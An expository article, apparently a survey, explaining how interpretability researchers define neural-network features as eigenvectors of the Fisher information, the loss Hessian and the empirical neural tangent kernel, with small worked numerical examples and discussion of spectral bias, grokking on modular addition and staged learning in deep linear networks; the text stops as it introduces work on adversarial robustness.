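# Defining neural network features as eigenvectors of the Fisher information, the loss Hessian and the neural tangent kernel

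## What the three matrices are and how they are related

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. They usually describe what they find in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network detects and uses, such as "the next word is a plural noun" or "there is a curved edge here". The term "feature" is common, but its definition is not fully settled.

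Some proposals define a network's features as the eigenvectors of a matrix built from its gradients (the rates at which the outputs change as the parameters change). Eigenvectors are the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. Three matrices have been used: the Fisher information from statistics, the Hessian of the loss from optimisation, and the neural tangent kernel from the theory of very wide networks. Under conditions that hold fairly often, all three have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

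### Why the word "feature" needs a definition

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, considers a network that behaves as though it can tell whether an input has some property. An interpreter wants a function of the network's activations and parameters whose value separates inputs with the property from those without it. A feature in this sense is a function that gives each input a number and is meant to capture one property the network detects. The main difficulty is deciding which functions qualify.

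Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them, and a good definition should distinguish features from mixtures. Restricting features to concepts that people understand is too narrow, because a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. Elhage and colleagues instead use a working definition of features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) write in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that interpretability has had empirical successes but lacks a theory that formally defines features and predicts when they emerge.

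Researchers moved away from the obvious candidate for a feature, the single neuron (one unit in a layer), because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in a vision model that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition explains this, with a layer storing more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. They trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because each active feature looks like a slight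 activation of its neighbours, but the interference is low if features are rarely active together.

Two tools for finding directions other than neurons recur throughout this literature: principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders. PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its use here to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the hidden states of a small network reading sentences word by word. PCA can return no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder, which can in principle undo it, is a second model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lin objects that such dictionaries may be incomplete and non-canonical, which is part of the motivation for trying gradients.

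Several 2026 papers dispute the case against neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, counted separately) in one open language model have one main job, and blames the messy neurons of early vision models on ordinary architectural faults. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output and finds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. *LLMs are not already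 clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Researchers still dispute whether neurons are the wrong unit. The gradient-based proposals do not depend on the answer, because they start from the parameters' effect on the output and do not need to choose axes for a layer's activations.

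### The Jacobian and the two matrices it produces

The three matrices are related through the Jacobian, J, which has one row for every network output on every data point and one column for every parameter. Each entry is the derivative of the row's output with respect to the column's parameter.

A model small enough to work by hand has two parameters and a single output, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Give it three inputs: A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (2, 0). The derivative of f with respect to θ₁ is x₁ and with respect to θ₂ is x₂, so each row of J is just the input itself:

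| Input | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying J by its transpose in one order gives the empirical neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ. The word "empirical" signals that it belongs to an actual finite network at its current parameters. Each entry of K is the dot product of two rows of J:

| K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
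| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Moving the parameters a small step ε along the gradient of the output on A changes the output on any input x by ε times K(x, A). In this example, the step raises the outputs on A and C by 2ε each and does not change the output on B.

Multiplying in the opposite order gives the Gauss-Newton matrix, G = JᵀJ, which has a row and a column for each parameter. In the example, G is diagonal, with entries 6 and 2. For a small parameter change dθ, the sum of the squared output changes is dθᵀG dθ. Raising θ₁ by 0.1 moves the three outputs by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, whose squares add up to 0.06, or 6 × 0.1². Raising θ₂ by 0.1 moves them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, whose squares add up to 0.02, or 2 × 0.1².

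### Why the two share their eigenvalues

The singular value decomposition of J is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in parameter space, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per data point, and the σᵢ are non-negative numbers. It follows that Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, which means J maps each parameter direction vᵢ to a function that assigns a number to each input in the data.

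Substituting the decomposition into the two products shows that G has eigenvectors vᵢ and K has eigenvectors uᵢ, both with eigenvalues σᵢ². A shorter argument needs no decomposition. If Gv = λv, then K(Jv) = J(JᵀJ)v = J(Gv) = λ(Jv), so Jv is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue unless Jv is zero. For a unit vector v, the squared length of Jv is vᵀGv = λ, so Jv is zero only when λ is zero.

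| Eigenvalue | Direction in parameter space | Pattern over A, B, C | Value on a new input (s, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | s |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | t |
| 0 | none | (1, 1, −1) | none |

As features, the patterns (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) are the first and second coordinates of the input. The pattern (1, 1, −1) is also an eigenvector of K, but it captures nothing that the model detects. C is the sum of A and B, so for any parameters, the model's output on C is the sum of its outputs on A and B. Every output pattern the model can produce is therefore orthogonal to (1, 1, −1), and no change in the parameters produces it.

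*Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (2025) describes the same correspondence for a simple network. Each unit eigenvector of the Fisher information corresponds to a function over inputs whose size is the square root of the eigenvalue. The kernel entry for two inputs is found by multiplying each function's values at those inputs and adding the products. In the small model, for example, the pattern (1, 1, 2) has length √6, and the kernel entry for A and C is 1 × 2 from the first coordinate plus 1 × 0 from the second, or 2.

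An eigenvector ψ of K assigns values only to the data points used to compute K, but a feature should also apply to new inputs. The kernel extends ψ to a new input x by summing ψ(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x) over the data points and dividing by the eigenvalue. For example, the input x = (3, 1) has kernel values 4, 2 and 6 with A, B and C. The pattern (1, 1, 2) gives 4 + 2 + 12 = 18, and dividing by 6 gives 3, the first coordinate of x. The pattern (1, −1, 0) gives 4 − 2 = 2, and dividing by 2 gives 1. The pattern (1, 1, −1) gives 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, as it does for every input, and its eigenvalue is also 0, so the formula is undefined. Lin uses the same formula without the division, which rescales each feature but doesn't change how it ranks inputs.

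In a linear model the rows of J are the inputs, so the eigenvectors of G are what PCA would return if it didn't first subtract the mean. Subtracting the mean reverses their order here, because the squared deviations from the mean add up to 2/3 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. So even in this small example, the direction that varies most across the data is not the one that has the largest effect on the outputs. In a deep network the two can differ much more, because the gradients are no longer a copy of the activations.

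With N data points, C outputs and P parameters, K has NC rows and G has P rows. Lin calculates that for 1,000 data points, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, J alone would fill 40,000 gigabytes. Standard software can multiply vectors by Jᵀ and then by J without storing J, which makes it possible to extract only the leading eigenvectors. For several outputs, Lin either treats the kernel of one output at a time or stacks all of them into one large matrix.

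The eigenvalues matter as well as the eigenvectors, because they also determine how quickly gradient descent learns each pattern. In practice they are very unequal. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) showed in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* that in wide networks with random weights, a few eigenvalues become very large while the others stay much smaller. For classifiers, the number of these outliers matches the number of classes. Singling out the "top" eigenvectors would make little sense if the eigenvalues were all similar in size.

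### When the Fisher information is the same matrix

For a network that assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible answer y given an input x, the Fisher information measures how much a small change in the parameters alters that distribution. It is the gradient of log p(y|x) times its own transpose, averaged over answers y drawn from the model's own distribution and summed over the data.

For regression, one usually assumes that y is the network's output f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The gradient of log p is then (y − f(x)) times the gradient of f. The average of (y − f(x))² under the model is 1, so the Fisher information is JᵀJ. In the three-point example, this is G, with eigenvalues 6 and 2.

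The Fisher information needs a weighting for classifiers, which turn their raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. Karakida and colleagues write it as JᵀQJ, where the matrix Q depends only on the softmax probabilities. With two classes and one raw output, the weight on a data point is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This weight is 1/4 when p is 1/2 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If the three-point model is such a classifier, every weight is 1/4 at θ = (0, 0), and the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, in the same ratio as before. At θ = (2, 0), the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, the weights are about 0.105, 0.105 and 0.018, and the eigenvalues become 0.28 and 0.21. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.3 because C, which had contributed most to the first coordinate, now has a much smaller weight than the other two points.

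The matching kernel in data space, Q^½KQ^½, uses the same weights and has the same eigenvalues. Its leading eigenvector is proportional to (0.32, 0.32, 0.27), so C, which had the largest value in the unweighted kernel, now has the smallest. Anyone who defines features as eigenvectors of a kernel therefore has to say whether the kernel is weighted.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives the general condition for equality. The Fisher information equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, with the loss's own weighting, when the model's distribution belongs to the exponential family and the network's outputs are that distribution's natural parameters. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that the second derivative of log p with respect to the outputs must not depend on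 y, so that averaging over y leaves it unchanged. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) notes that squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for regression and classification, meet this requirement.

The true Fisher is often confused with what machine-learning papers usually call the empirical Fisher, which replaces the average over the model's own answers with the correct answer from the training set. With squared-error loss, this multiplies each data point's contribution by the square of the model's error on that point. If the three-point model is off by 1 on A and exactly right on B and C, only A contributes. The empirical Fisher then has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and its leading eigenvector is (1, 1), which mixes the two coordinates that the true Fisher separates. If the model fits all three points exactly, the empirical Fisher is zero, while the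 true Fisher still has eigenvalues 6 and 2.

Kunstner and colleagues show that the two matrices approach each other at the minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution of answers and has enough data for its capacity, which is seldom the case for large networks. They also show that the main practical reason for the substitution doesn't hold, because drawing one answer at random from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. Karakida and colleagues follow statisticians in using "empirical" for a different matrix, which averages over sampled inputs but still over the model's own answers. Kunstner and colleagues call this matrix simply the Fisher.

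### What the Hessian adds

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, so it measures how the loss curves around the current parameter values. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025), which studies biological systems as well as artificial networks, describes the Hessian's eigenvectors near an optimum as combinations of parameters with independent effects on performance. It compares each eigenvalue to the stiffness of a spring that holds the corresponding combination in place.

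When the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the chain rule gives the Hessian as G plus a second term. That term is the sum, over the data points, of the error on each point times the second derivative of the network's output with respect to the parameters. In the three-point model, the output is linear in the parameters, so its second derivative is zero and the Hessian equals G whatever the errors are.

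The other part of the Hessian becomes nonzero if we replace θ₁ by a product of two parameters, so that f(x) = abx₁ + cx₂. Let the correct answers be 1, 1 and 2, which the model matches when ab = 1 and c = 0. At a = b = c = 0, neither a nor b affects the output to first order, and G has eigenvalues 0, 0 and 2. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 6, −6 and 2. The negative eigenvalue belongs to raising a and b together, which lowers the loss, but G has eigenvalue 0 in that direction. At the solution a = b = 1, the errors vanish and the Hessian and G agree again, with eigenvalues 12, 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue arises because raising a while lowering b to keep ab = 1 leaves the function unchanged. The eigenvalue for the first coordinate has doubled from 6 to 12 although the model computes the same function as before, so the spectrum depends on how the model is parameterized.

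Kunstner and colleagues prove the general version by bounding the gap between the Hessian and G. The bound shrinks with the errors and reaches zero at a perfect fit. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, observed the same trend in multi-layer linear networks on three standard image datasets, where formulas derived from the kernel predicted the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues more precisely as training went on. Starting from curvature rather than the kernel therefore makes little difference once a network has fitted its data well, but it can make a large difference in the middle of training, because some of the Hessian's eigenvectors may have no counterpart among the kernel's.

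### A task whose features are known in advance

These eigenvectors are candidate features. Testing them requires a network whose real features are already known, and the usual choice is a network trained on modular addition. It receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return their sum modulo p, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Lin uses p = 29, which gives 841 possible pairs, and trains on 70% of them, keeping the rest for testing. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons, each of which squares its input.

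Such networks exhibit grokking, which means they generalise suddenly, some time after fitting the training data. In Lin's run, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs while still getting every test pair wrong. Its test accuracy then climbed to 100% between about the 75th and 100th passes through the data.

The trained network uses Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the inputs. The first layer computes waves such as cos(2πka/p) and cos(2πkb/p) for a range of frequencies k. Squaring the sum of two such waves produces a term containing their product, and a trigonometric identity turns the product of two cosines into a cosine of a + b and a cosine of a − b. For each possible answer q, the output layer adds up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p), while the unwanted terms have scattered phases and largely cancel. With p = 29 there are 14 distinct frequencies. In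 the idealised sum, the correct answer scores 14, because every cosine equals 1, and each wrong answer scores −1/2.

This gives an investigator a definite list of functions: 28 of a, 28 of b, 28 of a + b and 28 of a − b, counting a sine and a cosine at each frequency. The investigator can then check whether the leading eigenvectors span the same spaces. A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, solves the task in a similar way but uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. The list for a transformer therefore has to come from the particular trained network, and a method that favoured smooth waves of every frequency would fail this check.

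## Why directions with large eigenvalues are learned first

The kernel has as many eigenvectors as rows, so anyone who uses the eigenvectors as features needs a way to rank them. Researchers usually rank them by eigenvalue. The main theoretical reason is that, while the kernel stays fixed, gradient descent removes error fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This holds almost exactly for very wide networks, but less reliably for networks whose kernel changes as they learn.

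### How the error shrinks along each eigenvector

Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training data and y the list of correct answers. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, its gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ(u − y). Gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, changes the parameters at the rate −ηJᵀ(u − y), where η is the learning rate. Multiplying by J gives the rate at which the outputs change:

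du/dt = −ηJJᵀ(u − y) = −ηK(u − y).

*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) uses this equation to apply results about kernels to neural networks. If K doesn't change, the equation splits into one independent equation per eigenvector. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate ηλ, so a fraction exp(−ηλt) of it remains after time t. It falls to 5% of its initial size after a time of about 3/(ηλ), and halving the eigenvalue doubles this time.

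In the three-point model, whose kernel has eigenvalues 6, 2 and 0, the remaining error is:

| Pattern over A, B, C | Eigenvalue | ηt = 0.1 | ηt = 0.5 | ηt = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 6 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the correct answers are (3, 1, 1), the sum of the three patterns, and both parameters start at zero. They both converge to 1, but at ηt = 0.5, θ₁ has reached 0.95 and θ₂ only 0.63. The outputs converge to (2, 0, 2), leaving an error of (1, 1, −1) that no setting of the parameters can remove.

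*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that the training of real networks splits up in the same way when they have far more parameters than data. Each parameter then has to move only slightly, so J and K hardly change. This is known as the lazy regime. The proofs can require enormous widths. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) relies on a theorem in which the number of hidden units grows with the seventh power of the number of data points. For 1,000 points that is 10²¹ units, before counting the other factors. The paper's own two-layer networks had at most 16,000 units for about 1,000 points, and the predictions still held well, so the theorem's width condition seems far stricter than necessary for simple tasks.

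### What the eigenfunctions are on circles and spheres

An eigenfunction is an eigenvector of the kernel, treated as a function of the input. Its shape depends on the network and the data distribution. If the data lie evenly around a circle, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. If the data lie evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere.

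Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. On the circle, the eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles shrinks as 1/k², so the learning time should grow as k². They tested this by training networks on one wave at a time until 5% of the error remained. The measured exponent of k was 1.94 for both the two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. With cross-entropy loss, which the theory doesn't cover, it was 2.34. For an ordinary sphere, the predicted time grows as about k³, and the measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. For higher-dimensional spheres, the predicted time grows roughly as k to the power of the dimension of the space containing the sphere.

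This tendency to fit large-eigenvalue patterns first is called spectral bias. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues demonstrated it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) by training a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They also trained a network on two classes of MNIST handwritten digits, with a wave added to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's best performance on held-out digits, but high-frequency noise barely affected it, because the network had learned the digits before it began to fit the noise.

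In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues added random changes to the parameters of a trained network and found that the high-frequency parts of its output decayed first. This result fits the fixed-kernel account less well, because a small random step should disturb the outputs most along the large-eigenvalue patterns, which here are the low frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that high frequencies require finely tuned parameters. If so, the effect comes from changes too large for the Jacobian to describe, and the experiment measures a different kind of sensitivity than the eigenvalues do.

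Whether low frequencies are learned first also depends on the architecture and dataset. Basri and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constant offsets added to each unit's input) gives eigenvalue zero to every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so it cannot represent a wave with three cycles, though it can represent one with four. When they adjusted only the output layer to fit 51 points from cos 3θ, the curve passed through every point using only even frequencies and swung wildly in between. Adding bias terms fixed the problem.

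The order of learning also depends partly on how densely the data cover each region of the input space. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) gives a learning time that is inversely proportional to the local density of the data. In one example, the network took 40 epochs (passes through the data) to find a good low-frequency fit in a sparse region, by which time it had fitted most of the high-frequency detail in a dense one. A network can therefore learn a fine distinction among common inputs before a crude one among rare inputs. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that a frequency bias is still present when the data are not uniform.

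### Why the eigenvalue is only half of the answer

A pattern's eigenvalue determines what fraction of it the network has learned by a given time, but how much there is to learn depends on the target, the function that produces the correct answers. Suppose the target in the three-point model has weights θ = (0.1, 3). At ηt = 0.5, the model has learned 95% of the first weight and 63% of the second, so its weights are about 0.095 and 1.9. Most of what it computes then comes from the second coordinate, which has the smaller eigenvalue. If the target didn't involve the first coordinate, the leading eigenvector would have no role in what the model learns.

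An eigenfunction's eigenvalue and its coefficient in the target also affect how much data a network needs to learn it. Bordelon and colleagues calculated the expected error along each eigenfunction for kernel regression, which gives the function that an infinitely wide network reaches when trained to zero loss. With very few examples, the error is proportional to the squared coefficient. With many examples, it is proportional to the squared coefficient divided by the squared eigenvalue. If two eigenfunctions have equal coefficients and one has a tenth of the other's eigenvalue, the error along the one with the smaller eigenvalue is then a hundred times larger.

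In high dimensions, this makes learning happen in distinct stages. For data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues found that learning the harmonics of degree k takes on the order of dᵏ examples. With a Gaussian kernel and 20-dimensional Gaussian data, the error dropped sharply at about 20 and 210 examples, as predicted. Finite networks behaved similarly. A four-layer network with 500 units per layer learned degree-2 targets only after it had more than 200 examples, and it made no progress on degree-4 targets in the range tested. The theory also matched the total error of a neural network trained on up to 8,000 MNIST digits.

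*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) compares two tasks on real images, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, using the kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were very similar for both pairs, but 0 versus 1 took fewer examples to learn because its labels lay mostly along the leading eigenfunctions, while the labels for 8 and 9 were spread more over eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. The paper also shows that any part of the target along eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero acts like noise, as (1, 1, −1) does in the three-point model.

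This matters for interpretability because a network's kernel before training contains no information about the labels. A large eigenvalue in that kernel means that the network would learn the corresponding pattern quickly if the target included it, but the kernel alone does not show whether the target includes it.

### Broad categories before fine ones

The best argument that spectral patterns can resemble human concepts comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). The paper studies deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity between them. The network is given an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. What it can learn depends on the matrix of correlations between items and properties. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which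 pairs a pattern over items with a pattern over properties. Each mode's singular value s measures the strength of the pairing.

An example adapted from theirs has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The modes are:

| Pattern over items | Relative singular value |
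|---|---|
| All four alike | 2.65 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 |

In a network with two weight layers, the strength a of each mode starts close to zero and grows at a rate proportional to 2a(s − a), where s is the mode's singular value. The factor a arises because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. A mode therefore grows very slowly while both layers have small weights, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Saxe and colleagues give the total time as (1/s) ln(s/ε), in units of the network's time constant, where ε is the starting strength. With ε = 0.001 and the singular values above, the network learns what all four items have in common by time 3.0, the difference between animals and plants by 4.3, and the two finer differences by 6.9.

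A network with one layer of weights would need 7.9, 7.5 and 6.9, so it would learn everything at about the same time. The two networks can represent exactly the same functions, but only the deeper one learns broad categories first.

Saxe and colleagues then prove that this order holds generally for data with a tree structure. In their model, properties pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate along a branch. Broader splits in the tree have larger singular values, so the network learns them sooner. Earlier simulations of nonlinear networks had shown the same progression, and developmental psychologists have reported it in young children. The theory also reproduces a type of mistake that children make. Partway through training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises, because the network has learned something about animals but doesn't yet distinguish birds from fish.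 The estimate falls later in training.

The theory also predicts when a category is too weak to learn. Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as its signal-to-noise ratio times the number of items and the number of properties in the category, divided by the square root of the total number of items times the total number of properties. The network doesn't learn a category at all if its coherence is below 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, just above the threshold.

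There is some evidence of similar structure in language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, tend to appear near each other in text. For an idealised tree, the paper proves that the top eigenvector of the co-occurrence matrix reflects how general a word is, and that the next eigenvectors separate broad branches first and then finer ones. The same pattern appears in word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, and in the output vectors that the language model Gemma 2B has for each word. In both, the leading eigenvectors matched the theory much better than they did after the words were shuffled. However, these are eigenvectors of similarities between word vectors, not of a gradient kernel, and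 the theory doesn't cover how a transformer is trained.

The order depends on the data and the loss as well as on the concepts. Saxe and colleagues show that if intermediate categories such as birds and fish differ sharply enough from one another, their singular values exceed those of the broader groups and the network learns them first. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that concepts in a simplified language model emerge as principal components of the training data, but that reweighting a squared-error loss makes the model learn all the components at the same time. An order can also appear when the penalty on large weights varies instead of training time. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied deep linear networks at the end of training and found that, as they lowered this penalty, the networks picked up one singular direction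 after another, in an order determined by the data.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that deep linear networks can represent only linear maps, however many layers they have. The exact solutions also assume small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which introduced these solutions, notes that correlations among the inputs would normally affect the outcome too. The theory explains why spectral modes can line up with categories, but in a setting much simpler than a modern network.

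### When the kernel changes during training

Saxe and colleagues' result also involves a spectrum, but not that of a fixed kernel. Their inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the kernel of a one-layer network has equal eigenvalues and implies no order of learning. In the two-layer network, the kernel's eigenvalue for a mode is 2a in the same units. It starts near zero and grows as the network learns the mode, so learning speeds up. The kernel at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to what the network will learn, though by the end it reflects what the network has learned.

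Even after training, a pattern with a larger kernel eigenvalue doesn't necessarily have a larger coefficient in the function. The final kernel also has eigenvectors that pair the items of one mode with the properties of another, and each one's eigenvalue is the sum of the two modes' strengths. In the example with four items, pairing canary versus salmon with the properties of the "all four alike" mode gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 2.65 = 3.65, while the animal–plant mode has an eigenvalue of 2 × 1.73 = 3.46. The mixed pairing ranks higher, but the trained network uses the animal–plant mode and doesn't use the mixed pairing at all.

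The modified three-point model, f(x) = abx₁ + cx₂, shows how a changing kernel can reverse the order of learning. The correct answers are again 3, 1 and 1, and training starts with a = b = 0.01 and c = 0. The kernel's eigenvalue for (1, 1, 2) is 6(a² + b²), which starts at 0.0012, and its eigenvalue for (1, −1, 0) is 2. At ηt = 0.5, about 96% of the error along (1, 1, 2) remains, compared with 5% in the original model. Along (1, −1, 0), 37% remains, as before. Then a and b grow rapidly, and by ηt = 1 the model has learned 94% of (1, 1, 2) and 86% of (1, −1, 0), with the eigenvalue for (1, 1, 2) approaching 12. If the kernel had stayed at its initial value, learning (1, 1, 2) would have taken thousands of times longer.

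The size of the initial weights largely determines which account applies. Kunin and colleagues describe two-layer networks in which very large initial weights lead to a nearly fixed kernel and very small ones lead to learning in steps. When the weights are very small, each neuron is at first too weak to affect the output. It rotates towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error, but its size changes much more slowly than its direction, and the loss barely falls. Once a neuron is large enough to affect the output, the loss falls quickly, the remaining error changes, and the other weak neurons begin to rotate towards directions that correlate with the new error.

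In linear networks, the features that appear at each step are singular modes, as in Saxe and colleagues' account. For networks trained on modular addition, Kunin and colleagues find that the Fourier features appear in decreasing order of coefficient size. The size of the coefficients in the data therefore predicts the order better here than a rule based on smoothness, which would put the lowest frequencies first.

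*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) extends the analysis of staged learning to larger initial weights. It studies targets that depend on only r directions of a d-dimensional input. The network first learns the target's average value. It then shifts its weights into the space spanned by the r directions, in a time that grows with the logarithm of d. Individual neurons line up with individual directions only after that, as small initial advantages grow. Learning still progresses from simple to complex overall, but the final stage is competitive, and each neuron's random starting position affects which direction it ends up with.

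### Real images and networks that learn features

Circles and trees are convenient because their eigenfunctions can be written down. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) gives approximate formulas for the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues on real images. The formulas apply to kernels that stay the same when all inputs are rotated together, including those of infinitely wide fully connected networks. The eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials in the PCA coordinates, a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian data. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a coefficient for its degree, multiplied by the variances of the PCA coordinates it contains.

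For example, take two PCA coordinates, z₁ with variance 1 and z₂ with variance 0.01, and let the degree coefficients be 0.1 for linear functions and 0.01 for quadratic ones:

| Leading term | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.1 |
| z₁² | 0.01 |
| z₂ | 0.001 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.0001 |
| z₂² | 0.000001 |

The network would learn a quadratic function of the strong coordinate before a linear function of the weak one.

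Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and tested it on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. It predicted how the error of kernel regression would fall with more data, and did not require computing the kernel matrix. The formula requires the degree coefficients to decrease quickly and the data to be roughly Gaussian and, for some kernels, high-dimensional. It worked less well on simpler data such as MNIST and tables of measurements, whose PCA coordinates are further from Gaussian.

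They also tested whether the order holds in networks that learn features. They trained three-layer ReLU networks, each on a single Hermite polynomial of Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, until the mean squared error fell to 0.1. The fixed-kernel eigenvalues predicted the order well, but training time grew as 1/√λ rather than 1/λ, so a polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue took about 10 times as long to learn instead of 100. This is good evidence that the eigenvalue order extends beyond the lazy regime, but limited evidence about which features emerge in ordinary training, because each network learned only one polynomial and so none had to compete.

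According to the formula, the initial kernel's eigenfunctions depend on the pixels' covariance and the network's architecture, but not on the labels. Two image collections with the same covariance would have nearly the same eigenfunctions, even if one showed animals and the other showed vehicles. In a fully connected network, any eigenvectors that correspond to animals or vehicles would therefore have to come from changes to the kernel during training.

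## The view that features are eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel

Researchers who treat kernel eigenvectors as features have used two kernels. Some use the kernel of an infinitely wide network, which stays fixed during training and can be calculated without training a network. This kernel has better theory behind it, but its eigenvectors don't depend on the labels. Others use the empirical kernel of a finite network at the end of training. It can reflect what the network has learned, but most of the theory's guarantees no longer apply.

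### Splitting a prediction into features

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the fixed kernel to study adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to fool an accurate classifier. A common explanation is that classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by tiny changes to the pixels. Testing this explanation requires a list of the patterns, which Tsilivis and Kempe took from the kernel.

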